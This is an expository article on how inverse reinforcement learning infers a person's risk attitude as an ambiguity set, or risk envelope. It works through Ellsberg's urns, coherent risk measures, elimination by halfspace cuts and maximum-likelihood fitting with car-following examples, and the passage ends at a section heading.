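# Overfitting of Ambiguity Sets Learned from Few Demonstrations in Inverse Reinforcement Learning

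## Background: inferring how a person weighs risk from their actions

Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) methods infer what a person is trying to achieve or avoid from the person's actions. An observer collects demonstrations, each recording a situation and the action the person took in it, and searches for aims that would make those actions sensible. In one branch of IRL, the observer also tries to infer how the person weighs risk, and describes this with an ambiguity set, which is a set of probability distributions, each of which the person treats as possibly true. The person acts as though the least favourable of these distributions were true.

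An observer who has only a few demonstrations can infer an ambiguity set that is too tight, too wide or in the wrong place. Predictions from that set then err in the same direction in similar situations. Some of these errors are due to overfitting, in which a fit follows accidents of the training demonstrations and predicts new ones worse than a more constrained fit would. Researchers have seen such errors in a few driving experiments. They estimate the set by elimination or by maximum likelihood, and both methods use ideas that roboticists took from decision theory and finance.

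### The usual assumption: people minimise expected cost

In ordinary reinforcement learning, a programmer supplies a reward function, a rule that scores outcomes, and a computer learns by trial and error to collect as much reward as it can. In chess the rule is easy to write: 1 for a win, −1 for a loss, 0 for a draw. For most tasks outside games, it is harder to write. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rawat and Rust, 2026), a survey of inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) and its counterpart in economics, repeats an example from robotics, where it is far from obvious which reward function would train a robot to scramble an egg. In IRL, which Ng and Russell introduced in 2000, someone who already does the task well demonstrates it, and an observer looks for a reward function under which the demonstrated behaviour would be the best available.

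Many systems copy a person's actions, but copying gives little guidance on roads and in traffic that the demonstrations didn't cover. Inferring a reward function can help because the person's aims still apply there. However, the textbook *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026) describes this inference problem as ill-posed, because several reward functions can make the same behaviour optimal. For instance, doubling every reward doesn't change which action is best.

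Work on risk usually uses costs instead of rewards. A cost is a reward with its sign reversed, so a person who maximises reward minimises cost. When outcomes are uncertain, most IRL methods also assume that the person minimises expected cost, which is the sum of the costs of all outcomes, each multiplied by its probability. Under this assumption, the person is risk-neutral, so a one-in-ten chance of a cost of 100 counts as much as a certain cost of 10.

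Singh, Lacotte and colleagues argue in *Risk-sensitive Inverse Reinforcement Learning via Semi- and Non-Parametric Methods* (2017) that people are often far from risk-neutral, and that a robot that assumes they are risk-neutral when predicting their actions could make dangerous mistakes. Majumdar and Pavone ask in *How Should a Robot Assess Risk?* (2017) whether a passenger would be happy to hear that a self-driving car does not crash on average.

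Economists have long used expected utility theory as a partial fix. It passes every cost through a curve before averaging, so that large costs can weigh more than proportionally. Singh and colleagues give two reasons for going beyond this theory. Experiments have repeatedly found choices that it cannot reproduce, and it does not distinguish between probabilities that a person knows and those the person does not.

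### Ellsberg's urns

In *Risk, Ambiguity, and the Savage Axioms* (1961), the decision theorist Daniel Ellsberg described a choice between known and unknown odds. One urn holds 50 red and 50 black balls. Another holds 100 red and black balls in a ratio the chooser doesn't know. Drawing the winning colour pays $100. Ellsberg asked people which urn they would rather draw from if red wins, and which if black wins. Most preferred the 50–50 urn both times.

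Suppose such a person has a single probability r of drawing red from the unknown urn. Preferring the 50–50 urn when red wins means that r is below 0.5. Preferring it when black wins means that 1 − r is below 0.5, so r would also have to be above 0.5, which is impossible. Valuing money nonlinearly does not remove the contradiction, because there are only two payoffs and the better bet is the one with the higher chance of $100. Ellsberg had gathered the answers informally, but he cited a nearly identical experiment by John Chipman that strongly supported them.

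A set of probabilities can account for this pattern. If a person thinks the share of red balls in the unknown urn could be anything from 0.4 to 0.6, and judges each bet by the least favourable share, then a bet on red is worth a 0.4 chance of the prize. A bet on black is worth the same, because its least favourable share of red is 0.6. Both are worse than the even chance from the other urn. Decision theorists call it risk when a person knows the probabilities and ambiguity when the person does not. Ellsberg concluded that many people act conservatively under ambiguity, choosing as if bad outcomes were somewhat more likely than in their own best estimates, though they do not expect the worst.

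A small minority preferred the unknown urn for both colours. Someone who believes the other urn is 50–50 and judges each bet by its least favourable probability would never have that preference. An observer who assumes such worst-case reasoning will therefore misdescribe these people, however much data the observer has.

### Coherent risk measures

A risk measure is a rule that turns an uncertain cost into one number, so that a person can compare gambles. Expected cost and the largest possible cost are both examples. In *Coherent Measures of Risk*, a paper about finance, Artzner, Delbaen and colleagues (1999) proposed four properties that a sensible rule should have, and called any rule with all four "coherent". Majumdar and Pavone interpret these properties for robotics by imagining an agency that certifies robots. Before a robot may operate, its owner must deposit enough money to satisfy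 the agency that the owner can cover the costs, and the risk is the size of the deposit.

- Monotonicity: if one robot costs at least as much as another in every possible outcome, its deposit must be at least as large.
- Translation invariance: a fixed extra charge, due whatever happens, raises the deposit by exactly that charge.
- Positive homogeneity: if every cost doubles, the deposit doubles, as it would after a change of currency.
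- Subadditivity: the deposit for two robots together is no larger than the two separate deposits added up, because one robot may do well when the other does badly.

Some popular rules violate these seemingly mild requirements. Engineers often score a plan by the mean plus the variance of its cost, which violates monotonicity. Majumdar and Pavone compare a controller with costs of 1, 2, 3 or 4 in four equally likely cases to a rival with costs of 2, 2, 3 or 4 in the same cases. The rival never has a lower cost, but it scores 3.44 and the better controller scores 3.75, so a robot that minimized this score would choose the rival.

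Subadditivity is more debatable than the rest. It makes obvious sense for two robots or two investments, but Majumdar and Pavone are less sure about two costs of a single movement, such as those of a humanoid robot's posture and gaze direction, because no robot could carry out the two parts separately.

### The representation theorem and the risk envelope

What makes coherent measures useful for IRL is a theorem that ties each of them to a set of probability distributions. Take a finite list of outcomes, and let Z(i) be the cost in outcome i. A risk measure is coherent if and only if there is a closed and convex set P of probability distributions such that, for every uncertain cost Z,

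risk(Z) = max over q in P of E_q[Z], where E_q[Z] = Σ q(i) Z(i).

In other words, the risk is the highest expected cost under any distribution q in the set. (Convex means that any mixture of two distributions in the set is also in the set.) The set P, called the risk envelope, is the ambiguity set that belongs to one particular coherent risk measure. The name is still standard, and *Bayesian Risk-Sensitive Policy Optimization For MDPs With General Loss Functions* (2025) uses it in stating the theorem for a continuous range of possibilities.

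One direction of the theorem has a short proof. Expected cost under any single q has all four properties, and taking the maximum over several q preserves them. Subadditivity, for example, is preserved because the maximum of a sum cannot exceed the sum of the maxima. The converse needs a more technical argument, but the required set P is easy to define. It consists of exactly those distributions q for which E_q[Z] ≤ risk(Z) for every uncertain cost Z. Each Z contributes one linear inequality on q, so someone who knew a person's risk figure for every conceivable Z could reconstruct the envelope from these inequalities. An observer in IRL has much less information, because demonstrations show actions but not the risk figures.

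The theorem does not establish what the envelope means psychologically. A person who knows the probabilities but gives extra weight to bad outcomes can have the same envelope as someone who distrusts the probabilities and plays it safe, in which case the two act alike. Singh and colleagues count this as an advantage, since a single model covers aversion to both risk and ambiguity. But it also means that nobody can infer a person's beliefs from an estimated envelope.

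Majumdar, Singh and colleagues (2017), in *Risk-sensitive Inverse Reinforcement Learning via Coherent Risk Models*, brought this theory into IRL. They assume the demonstrator has an envelope and try to estimate it. Ratliff and Mazumdar (2017), in *Inverse Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning*, instead combined a looser class of risk measures with value functions from behavioural economics, in which a loss counts for more than an equal gain.

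To keep the computation manageable, Majumdar and colleagues restrict the envelope to polytopes, sets with flat faces and a finite number of corners. The demonstrator then chooses the action u that solves

min over u of max over q in P of E_q[cost of u].

For a fixed action, expected cost is linear in q, so its maximum over a polytope occurs at a corner. Two envelopes can therefore differ greatly and still lead to the same action if they agree at the corner that matters in that situation.

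### From risk neutrality to the worst case

The envelope's size and shape determine how cautious the person is. If P contains only the nominal distribution p (the true outcome probabilities, or the best single estimate of them), the maximum is over a single distribution, so the risk is the ordinary expected cost and the person is risk-neutral. If P is the whole probability simplex, the set of all distributions over the listed outcomes, the maximum puts all the probability on the costliest outcome, however unlikely it is, and the person plans only for the worst case. With three outcomes, the simplex is a triangle, and each corner represents certainty that a particular outcome will happen.

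Neither extreme describes a careful driver well. Planning for the average outcome gives little weight to a rare crash. Majumdar and Pavone point out that a car that aimed only to avoid crashing would stay in the garage.

Conditional value at risk, or CVaR, is a familiar measure between expected cost and worst-case cost. It is the average cost over the worst fraction α of cases, so it equals expected cost when α = 1 and covers only the costliest cases as α shrinks. The corresponding envelope contains every distribution q that raises no nominal probability by more than a factor of 1/α, so that q(i) ≤ p(i)/α for each outcome i. At α = 0.5, an outcome with a nominal probability of 0.1 can count for up to 0.2. Once α is as small as the smallest nominal probability, the envelope is the whole simplex. In 2014 the Basel Committee on Banking Supervision changed its guidelines so that banks would assess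 market risk with CVaR instead of value at risk, which is the cost that losses exceed only with a chosen small probability. Value at risk is not subadditive, and it does not depend on how bad the losses are beyond that threshold.

CVaR has one adjustable number, α, while a general polytope has many. The polytope can therefore describe people whom no value of α fits, but an observer has to estimate more numbers from the same demonstrations.

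### An example with two outcomes

A small car-following problem shows how an envelope affects behaviour and how much of the envelope can be inferred from that behaviour. It is a much simplified version of the simulator task used by Singh and colleagues, in which participants had to follow an erratic lead car as closely as they could without colliding.

The driver of the following car picks a number u, which one can think of as the gap to the leader in arbitrary units. If the leader brakes, the cost is (6 − u)², so a gap of 6 would have been ideal. If the leader does not brake, the cost is (u − 2)², and a gap of 2 would have been ideal. Suppose that the probability of braking is q. The expected cost is

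q(6 − u)² + (1 − q)(u − 2)².

Its derivative with respect to u is −2q(6 − u) + 2(1 − q)(u − 2), which is zero when u = 2 + 4q. The best gap increases from 2 when braking is impossible to 6 when it is certain. The nominal probability of braking is 0.3, so a risk-neutral follower chooses a gap of 2 + 4 × 0.3 = 3.2.

Situations A and B each add a cost that the follower cannot control. In A, the added cost is 20 if the leader brakes, perhaps because the leader brakes only when there is a long queue ahead. In B, it is 20 if the leader does not brake, perhaps because both cars then miss their exit. Neither addition affects a risk-neutral follower's choice, because the expected cost changes by 20q in A and by 20(1 − q) in B, and neither amount depends on u. The risk-neutral gap is 3.2 in both situations.

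Take instead a follower whose envelope lets the probability of braking range over [0.2, 0.4]. In A, the cost with braking exceeds the cost without it by

(6 − u)² + 20 − (u − 2)² = 52 − 8u,

which is positive for every gap below 6.5. Braking is the bad outcome at any gap worth considering, so the least favourable probability of braking is the highest in the interval, 0.4. The follower picks 2 + 4 × 0.4 = 3.6. In B the same difference is 12 − 8u, which is negative for every gap above 1.5. The bad outcome is now that the leader does not brake, the least favourable probability of braking is 0.2, and the follower picks 2 + 4 × 0.2 = 2.8.

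The same calculation gives the gaps for other envelopes around the nominal value of 0.3:

| Follower | Range for the probability of braking | Gap in A | Gap in B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk-neutral | 0.3 only | 3.2 | 3.2 |
| Follower in the example | 0.2 to 0.4 | 3.6 | 2.8 |
| CVaR with α = 0.75 | 0.07 to 0.4 | 3.6 | 2.27 |
| Pure worst case | 0 to 1 | 6 | 2 |

An observer who knows the costs can infer the probability q from the gap u, since q = (u − 2)/4. A gap of 3.6 in A corresponds to a probability of 0.4, and a gap of 2.8 in B to a probability of 0.2. As with Ellsberg's urns, these answers are contradictory if the follower has a single estimate of the chance of braking. Changing the costs of the gap while keeping risk neutrality would not help, because the added 20 never interacts with u, so a risk-neutral follower with any fixed probability would keep the same gap in A and B. An expected-utility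 model with a curved cost could produce some difference between the two situations, so this example alone does not rule that model out, and the urns are stronger evidence against it.

A demonstration in A fixes the upper end of the interval at 0.4 but leaves the lower end completely open, and a demonstration in B fixes the lower end but leaves the upper end completely open. An observer cannot distinguish the follower in the example from the CVaR follower by watching them in A, however often, even though their gaps in B differ by more than half a unit.

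Demonstrations are usually scarce when a model is made for one person, because the data have to come from that person, and a system that needs months of recordings before it adapts would not be useful. Rawat and Rust describe a route-preference model for Google Maps that pooled 110 million trips, whereas Singh and colleagues had about one minute of training data for each driver.

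## Narrowing the set by elimination

Majumdar and colleagues estimate a risk envelope by ruling distributions out. The observer starts with the whole probability simplex, which contains every distribution and therefore the demonstrator's envelope. For each demonstration, the observer removes a part of the simplex that does not fit the action, and what remains is the estimate. Singh and colleagues call this "sequential halfspace pruning", where a half-space is everything on one side of a flat boundary. With three outcomes, the observer draws a straight line across the triangular simplex for each demonstration and discards one side. The observer does not have to assume a formula such as CVaR or guess how many corners the envelope has.

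### From one action to one cut

Suppose for now that the observer knows the costs. In a given situation, let g_i(u) be the cost of action u if outcome i happens, and let u* be the action the demonstrator took. Under a distribution v, the expected cost of u* is Σ v(i) g_i(u*).

The method relies on the Karush–Kuhn–Tucker (KKT) conditions, a set of equations and inequalities that the solution of a constrained optimisation problem must satisfy. They extend the familiar rule that a smooth curve has zero slope at its lowest point. For a demonstrator who minimises the highest expected cost over an envelope P, they imply that P contains at least one distribution v̄ with two properties:

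- Under v̄, the expected cost has zero slope at u*.
- Under v̄, the expected cost of u* equals the demonstrator's risk.

Often v̄ is the corner of P that is least favourable at u*. Sometimes two corners tie, and the cost rises under one if the demonstrator does a little more and under the other if it does a little less. Then v̄ is a mixture of the two, which belongs to P because P is convex.

The observer does not know v̄, but can search all the distributions that have the first property for the one with the highest expected cost:

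maximise Σ v(i) g_i(u*) over all v in the simplex, subject to Σ v(i) g_i′(u*) = 0,

where g_i′ is the slope of g_i. This is a linear program, since the unknown probabilities v(i) enter only in weighted sums, and computers solve such problems quickly. Majumdar and colleagues needed about a tenth of a second on a 2015 laptop for each two seconds of driving. An action with several components, such as steering and acceleration, contributes one slope equation for each component.

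Call the maximum t. The observer then keeps only the distributions q for which Σ q(i) g_i(u*) ≤ t. This cut cannot remove any part of the true envelope, because for every q in P

Σ q(i) g_i(u*) ≤ demonstrator's risk = Σ v̄(i) g_i(u*) ≤ t.

The first inequality holds because the risk is the highest expected cost in P. The last holds because v̄ satisfies the slope equation and so is one of the candidates in the search. The full algorithm repeats this step:

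1. Start with the whole simplex.
2. Solve the linear program for the next demonstration.
3. Intersect the current set with the resulting half-space.
4. Continue until the demonstrations run out, and return what is left.

Every half-space contains P, so their intersection does too and is therefore an outer approximation of P. The argument requires the best action to satisfy the KKT conditions, but worse actions may satisfy them too. Singh and colleagues note that the guarantee therefore holds even when the costs are not convex.

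### The cuts in the car-following example

In situation A, the follower with the envelope [0.2, 0.4] keeps a gap of 3.6. At that gap the cost is 2.4² + 20 = 25.76 if the leader brakes and 1.6² = 2.56 if not. The slope of the expected cost is 2(u − 2 − 4q), which is zero at u = 3.6 only if q = 0.4. The linear program therefore has a single candidate, whose expected cost is 0.4 × 25.76 + 0.6 × 2.56 = 11.84. The cut is

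25.76q + 2.56(1 − q) ≤ 11.84, or q ≤ 0.4.

The estimated set is [0, 0.4], and its lower end is not yet constrained. From this set, the observer would predict that the follower keeps a gap of 2 in situation B, but the follower actually keeps 2.8. A demonstration in B adds the missing lower bound, q ≥ 0.2.

With few error-free demonstrations, the estimated set can therefore be too wide but never too tight. For one of the ten drivers in the 2017 experiment, it was almost the entire simplex. Singh and colleagues prove that, under some restrictive conditions, predictions from the set become exact as the number of suitable demonstrations goes to infinity.

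Some error-free demonstrations remove nothing from the set. Suppose traffic behind the follower makes any gap above 3.4 impossible. The follower would prefer a gap of 3.6 in A but settles for 3.4. The observer can infer only that a larger gap would not have raised the expected cost under v̄, so the slope equation becomes an inequality, here q ≥ 0.35. Among the distributions that satisfy it, q = 1 has the highest expected cost, so the resulting cut, q ≤ 1, excludes nothing.

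Cuts also become looser when there are more outcomes. Suppose the leader has a third option, accelerating, with a cost of u² and so an ideal gap of 0, but the follower rules it out and acts as before. The observer sees a gap of 3.6 and does not know that the follower has ruled out accelerating, so it must consider every distribution with the right slope. One of them gives braking a probability of 0.6 and accelerating 0.4, at an expected cost of 20.64. Because the cut has to allow for this distribution, it now permits a probability of braking of up to 0.78 even if accelerating has zero probability, up from 0.4 with two outcomes.

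Singh and colleagues point out that the observer can get tighter cuts by searching the current set instead of the whole simplex. The proof still holds because v̄ lies in the true envelope, which the current set contains. If earlier demonstrations had limited the probability of accelerating to 0.1, the bound of 0.78 would fall to 0.49.

### Unknown costs and longer plans

The observer usually has to learn the costs as well. Singh and colleagues treat the cost as a weighted sum of known features, such as the distance to the leader, with unknown weights c(h). The program then contains products v(i)c(h), so it is no longer linear. They replace each product with a new variable, which makes the program linear again, and prune the set of these variables instead. The new variables need not factor back into one distribution and one list of weights, so the pruned set can include combinations that no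 demonstrator could have, which is another reason the estimate can be too wide.

In the driving game of Majumdar and colleagues, a driver prepares for the leader's next manoeuvre and then reacts to it. The observer sees that reaction but not the ones the driver had planned for other possible manoeuvres. Majumdar and colleagues therefore infer the cost weights from the observed reactions, use them to compute the missing reactions, and then solve the linear program. The linear program takes the results of the first two steps as correct, so any error in them carries over into the cut. The containment proof does not account for such errors.

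### Noisy actions

The proof also assumes that every recorded action is exactly the best one for the demonstrator. Aswani, Shen and Siddiq (2015), in *Inverse Optimization with Noisy Data*, give three reasons why real decisions depart from this assumption: measurements contain errors, people do not always choose what is best for them, and the model may not match how they decide.

Suppose that the follower's gap in each demonstration differs from the intended gap by a normally distributed error with mean zero and standard deviation 0.4. Because q = (u − 2)/4, the error in the probability that the observer infers has a standard deviation of 0.1. The observer computes each cut over the full simplex. An action in A that implies a probability of 0.47 produces the cut q ≤ 0.47, which leaves the true envelope intact. An action that implies 0.31 produces the cut q ≤ 0.31, which removes part of the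 envelope. The two errors do not cancel, because the observer keeps the lowest upper bound and the highest lower bound.

The figures in the table below are calculated for this example and do not come from any of the driving studies. The true ends of the envelope are 0.4 and 0.2.

| Demonstrations in each situation | Average of the lowest upper bound (A) | Average of the highest lower bound (B) | Chance that the bounds cross |
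|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.40 | 0.20 | 8% |
| 5 | 0.28 | 0.32 | 62% |
| 10 | 0.25 | 0.35 | 91% |
| 30 | 0.20 | 0.40 | over 99% |
| 100 | 0.15 | 0.45 | over 99% |

When the bounds cross, no distribution satisfies all the cuts, so the estimated set is empty. With ten demonstrations in each situation, this happens about 90% of the time. More demonstrations make an empty set more likely, because a larger sample contains more extreme errors. The data are still informative, since the average of a hundred implied probabilities in A would typically differ from 0.4 by only about 0.01.

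When the set is empty, the observer at least knows that something is wrong. An observer who sees only situation A cannot tell, because A yields only upper bounds, which never contradict one another. No envelope makes gaps of both 3.6 and 3.5 exactly optimal in A, but the algorithm accepts both and returns [0, 0.375]. After ten demonstrations the upper end averages 0.25, which is below even the nominal probability of 0.3. The model then predicts a gap of about 3.0 every time A recurs, although this cautious follower intends 3.6 and a risk-neutral one would keep 3.2.

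Searching only the current set tightens the cuts when actions are error-free, but makes the method more fragile when they contain errors. If the current set is [0, 0.35] and the next action implies 0.42, no distribution in the set satisfies the slope equation, so the linear program has no solution.

Majumdar and colleagues had 30 two-second training periods for each driver and computed one cut from each period. The table does not show how much noise affected their estimates. Their game had five outcomes, and with more than two outcomes the cuts are loose, which leaves a margin that can absorb some errors. In the two-outcome example there is no margin, because each cut touches the true envelope exactly.

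### Cuts that the observer cannot undo

Majumdar and colleagues acknowledge that their method cannot "undo" a cut, and they name outliers and changes in a person's behaviour as problems still to solve. They write that if a driver switched from risk-averse to risk-neutral driving midway through the demonstrations, their method would classify the driver as risk-averse.

Whether it does depends on where the first envelope lies. If the follower in the example starts with [0.2, 0.4] and later becomes risk-neutral, the later actions in A and B add the cuts q ≤ 0.3 and q ≥ 0.3, and the estimate correctly shrinks to the single value 0.3. The problem they describe arises when the cautious envelope excludes the nominal distribution. If the follower starts with [0.5, 0.7] instead, a risk-neutral action contradicts the observer's earlier cut q ≥ 0.5. An observer who searches only the current set finds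 no solution for that action, and if the observer then skips it, the estimate stays risk-averse.

The opposite change, from risk-neutral to cautious, is worse. The early cuts reduce the set to the single value 0.3. The later actions add the cuts q ≤ 0.4 and q ≥ 0.2, which 0.3 already satisfies, so the set stays the same however long the follower drives cautiously.

### Slack and tolerated suboptimality

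The same difficulty arises in inverse optimisation, a neighbouring field that infers the unknown parts of an optimisation problem from its solutions. *Inverse Optimization*, a review by Chan, Mahmood and Zhu (2021), separates classical methods, which require every observed decision to be exactly optimal, from data-driven methods, which penalise departures from optimality. Most of this work estimates a cost function rather than an ambiguity set, so it suggests remedies for hard cuts but does not test them on risk envelopes.

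One remedy is slack, which lets a condition fail by a limited amount. *Data-Driven Inverse Optimization for Marginal Offer Price Recovery in Electricity Markets* (2023) describes adding slack variables to the KKT conditions, so that an observed decision need only be approximately optimal. In the car-following example, the observer could let the slope of the expected cost be anywhere between −1.6 and 1.6 instead of exactly zero. Each upper bound then moves up by 0.2, or two standard deviations of the noise. This raises the chance that none of ten noisy cuts in A removes the true upper end from about 0.1% to 79%.

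With this allowance, an error-free action gives the weaker bound q ≤ 0.6 instead of q ≤ 0.4. The allowance also becomes less reliable as data accumulate. With a hundred demonstrations, the chance that the true upper end remains in the set falls to 10%. Fixed slack restores the guarantee for any number of demonstrations only if the errors have a known maximum and the slack covers it.

The observer can instead apply the allowance to the cost. *Data-driven Inverse Optimization with Imperfect Information* (Mohajerin Esfahani, Shafieezadeh-Abadeh and colleagues, 2015) considers a person who accepts any action whose cost is within δ of the minimum, and penalises a model only for suboptimality beyond δ. In situation A, an envelope with upper end b makes the action u suboptimal by (u − 2 − 4b)², so a tolerance of δ = 0.64 moves each bound by the same 0.2 as before. This version is easier to interpret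 because δ is in the units of the cost.

If the observer does not know δ, Mohajerin Esfahani and colleagues suggest looking for the model that explains all the actions with the smallest δ. In the example, this puts b halfway between the lowest and highest implied probabilities. Unlike the lowest bound, this estimate is right on average, but it depends entirely on the two most extreme actions. It is also no longer an outer approximation, because the observer is fitting the upper end instead of bounding it. They recommend this only when people's imperfect choices are the sole source of error, since a person who settles for second best will keep doing so. If the error comes from measurement noise, the observer should filter it out and try to predict the intended actions.

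The observer can also leave some demonstrations unexplained. Chan and colleagues describe methods that require a good fit only for a chosen share of the decisions, which limits the influence of outliers. For the cuts in A, this could mean ignoring the two lowest of ten upper bounds. The third lowest averages 0.33, which is still below 0.4 but closer to it than 0.25 is. Mohajerin Esfahani and colleagues warn that such a rule can enlarge the set of models that fit, and the computation is harder because the observer must choose which demonstrations to ignore.

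When the same situation recurs exactly, averaging is simpler. *Pooled Inverse Optimization* (2026) treats repeated noisy observations as observations of one underlying decision, averages them, and infers from the average. In situation A, averaging ten gaps gives an upper end that is typically off by about 0.03. Repetition does not help with the lower end. Similarly, the paper notes that in linear problems, repeated observations of one decision narrow down the decision but do not identify the objective behind it. Drivers rarely face exactly the same situation twice, so to pool observations, the observer would have to decide which situations are similar enough.

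### Why slack does not remove the bias

Aswani and colleagues prove that two existing methods that choose the parameters needing the least total slack are statistically inconsistent, meaning that their estimates can settle on wrong values even with unlimited data. In *Inverse Optimal Control with Constraint Relaxation*, Rickenbach, Lahr and Zeilinger (2025) explain that the least-squares version is biased because the noisy action appears in the coefficients that multiply the unknown parameters, as well as in the quantity to be fitted. They add that the method has worked well in practice when the noise is small.

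The car-following example avoids this bias because its slope, 2(u − 2 − 4q), contains no product of u and q. Least squares therefore gives the plain average of the implied probabilities. If the cost of a wrong gap rose three times as steeply when the leader brakes, the slope would contain such a product and the bias would appear.

Rickenbach and colleagues also show that noise can hide that an action was at its limit. In the case where traffic prevents gaps above 3.4, an exact measurement leads to no cut. If a measurement error of 0.05 makes the observer record 3.35 instead, the action seems to be a free choice, the slope condition becomes an equation again, and the resulting cut, q ≤ 0.34, removes the true upper end of 0.4. Slack would have to cover the distance between the limit and the gap the follower wanted, which the observer does not know. Rickenbach and colleagues replace the sharp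 distinction between free and limited actions with a gradual penalty. In simulations of three systems, this gave better estimates from noisy demonstrations than the traditional forms of slack.

Aswani and colleagues propose measuring error in the actions themselves. The observer chooses the parameters whose predicted actions are closest, in squared distance, to the recorded ones. They prove that these parameters converge to the right values if the model is correct and the data can identify them. They also prove that the problem is NP-hard, so no known algorithm solves every large case efficiently. *A Fenchel-Young Loss Approach to Data-Driven Inverse Optimization* (2025) likewise aims for predicted decisions that are close to the observed ones on average.

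Another way to handle imperfect actions is to give every action a probability, with better actions more likely, and choose the set that makes the recorded actions most probable. *Uncertainty Quantification in Data-Driven Inverse Optimization via Bayesian Inference* (2026) contrasts such a likelihood with the standard losses. Singh and colleagues had earlier used a likelihood for driving, partly because the linear program that produces the cuts can't be used when a driver plans for several of the leader's manoeuvres in a row. In that case, the KKT conditions become nonlinear in plans that the observer never sees.

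## Fitting a parameterised set by maximum likelihood

Majumdar and colleagues could compute a driver's unseen reactions because the driver in their model plans for only one manoeuvre. No uncertainty remains after that manoeuvre, so each best reaction is the solution of an ordinary control problem. Singh and colleagues let the driver look two manoeuvres ahead. The longer lookahead consistently improved even the risk-neutral model used for comparison, but it made elimination impossible.

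### Why elimination fails for longer plans

In their simulator, the leader began a manoeuvre every 1.5 seconds, choosing at random between doing nothing (probability 0.3), accelerating (0.3), decelerating (0.3) and changing lanes (0.1). A driver who looks two manoeuvres ahead has a reaction ready for each of the four possible first manoeuvres, and each reaction has to allow for four possible second ones. To work out the three reactions that the driver did not need, the observer would have to know how the driver weighs the risk of the second manoeuvre, which depends on the envelope the observer is trying to find.

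The search for the highest expected cost then changes from a linear program to a non-convex problem, so a solver may stop at a local peak that is not the highest. This would undermine the guarantee behind elimination, because a cut based on a lower peak could remove part of the true envelope even if every action were error-free.

Singh and colleagues therefore gave the set a fixed form with a few adjustable numbers and looked for the numbers that make the recorded actions most probable.

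### A lower and an upper limit on each probability

The set is a polytope whose faces can move but not turn. The observer first chooses a list of normals a_1, …, a_M, which are the directions that the faces point in. Each normal has one coefficient per outcome, and a_j·v is the sum of the probabilities in v weighted by those coefficients. The envelope P_r contains every distribution v in the simplex for which

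a_j·v ≤ b(j) − r(j), for j = 1, …, M.

Here b(j) is the largest value of a_j·v over the simplex. When the offset r(j) is zero, face j just touches the simplex and removes nothing. Raising r(j) moves the face inward.

Singh and colleagues call this representation semi-parametric. Ratliff and Mazumdar choose a formula for their value function in advance and fit only its parameters. A polytope needs no such formula, and with enough normals it can match any polytopic envelope.

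For the driving data, Singh and colleagues used eight normals, one in each direction along each of the four axes. The positive normal for outcome i gives the constraint v(i) ≤ 1 − r(j), because v(i) is at most 1 in the simplex. The negative normal gives v(i) ≥ r(j), because −v(i) is at most 0. The eight offsets therefore set a lower and an upper limit on the probability of each manoeuvre.

This family includes the set containing only the nominal distribution, the whole simplex and every CVaR envelope, since CVaR only puts an upper limit on each probability. It cannot express a comparison between two outcomes. Suppose a driver considers every distribution in which the leader is at least as likely to decelerate as to accelerate. *Unifying Practical Uncertainty Representations* (2008) describes how to find the tightest limits around any such set by taking the lowest and highest probability of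 each outcome within it. For this driver, the only limit that excludes anything is a maximum of 0.5 on accelerating. The resulting set contains a distribution in which the leader accelerates half the time and never decelerates, which the driver would reject. This is misspecification, so more data cannot correct it. Singh and colleagues suggest that the observer could instead take the normals from the cuts of the earlier elimination method.

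With limits of this kind, the least favourable distribution is easy to find. Every outcome starts at its lower limit, and the remaining probability goes to the outcome with the highest cost until it reaches its upper limit, then to the outcome with the next highest cost, and so on. The limits and costs below are invented for illustration.

| Leader's manoeuvre | Lower limit | Upper limit | Cost to the follower | Least favourable probability |
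|---|---|---|---|---|
| Does nothing | 0.20 | 0.50 | 4 | 0.20 |
| Accelerates | 0.10 | 0.40 | 6 | 0.10 |
| Decelerates | 0.20 | 0.50 | 20 | 0.50 |
| Changes lanes | 0.05 | 0.30 | 8 | 0.20 |

The lower limits account for 0.55 of the probability. Of the remaining 0.45, decelerating gets 0.30, which brings it to its upper limit, and changing lanes gets 0.15. The risk is 13.0, compared with an expected cost of 9.8 under the simulator's true probabilities.

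### From a set to the probability of an action

A likelihood requires a probability for every action the driver could have taken. A driver can steer and accelerate in infinitely many ways over 1.5 seconds, and Singh and colleagues could not find a workable method for summing over them, so they used a finite set instead. For each driver, they grouped similar control inputs from the training minute using K-means clustering, which represents each group by its average. This gave 15 typical input sequences for the first 1.5 seconds of the plan and 5 coarser ones for the next 1.5 seconds. The fit then uses whichever of the 15 sequences is closest to what the driver did.

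In this simplified model, the driver commits to a whole sequence before knowing the leader's next manoeuvre, even though the sequence continues for 0.8 seconds after that manoeuvre starts. If the driver brakes half a second after the leader, the model therefore treats the braking as decided beforehand. If the leader happened to decelerate unusually often in the training minute, the fit could count some ordinary reactions as caution.

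The model evaluates the menu by working backwards, a procedure that control theorists call a Bellman recursion:

1. Take one first sequence u and one possible first manoeuvre j. For each of the 5 second sequences, compute its cost under all four second manoeuvres, and find the highest expected cost over P_r.
2. Combine the 5 results into one number with a soft minimum, a smooth substitute for the lowest of them. Call it s(u, j).
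3. For each first sequence u, find its risk, τ(u) = max over v in P_r of Σ v(j) [cost of u under manoeuvre j + s(u, j)].
4. Give each first sequence the probability exp(−βτ(u)), divided by the sum of the same expression over all 15.

The last step is the Boltzmann rule, which makes lower-risk sequences exponentially more likely. The parameter β sets how strongly risk affects the choice. The driver chooses almost at random when β is near zero and nearly always picks the lowest-risk sequence when β is very large. The fit does not adjust β. For each recorded segment, the recursion solves 15 × 4 × 5 = 300 small linear programs for the second stage and 15 for the first.

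The recursion uses a soft minimum because a true minimum would have a kink wherever two sequences tie. The standard formula is −log Σ exp(−τ), but Singh and colleagues found that an average of the costs, weighted by Boltzmann probabilities, was more stable in their experiments. If each of the five second sequences costs 10, the standard formula gives 8.4 and the average gives 10. They state that the gradient formulas keep the same form, but these formulas are only approximate for the average because they omit how its weights change with the parameters.

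The car-following example shows why a likelihood handles noisy actions better than elimination does. In situation A, an envelope whose upper end is b gives a gap u the risk (u − 2 − 4b)² plus a term that does not depend on u, which cancels when the model divides by the sum over the menu. If the menu contains many closely spaced gaps, the choice probabilities follow a normal curve centred on 2 + 4b, and β = 3.125 gives this curve a standard deviation of 0.4, the same as the noise in the earlier example. The maximum-likelihood estimate of b is then the average of the implied probabilities, whereas elimination keeps the lowest of them.

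### Fitting the limits and the cost weights together

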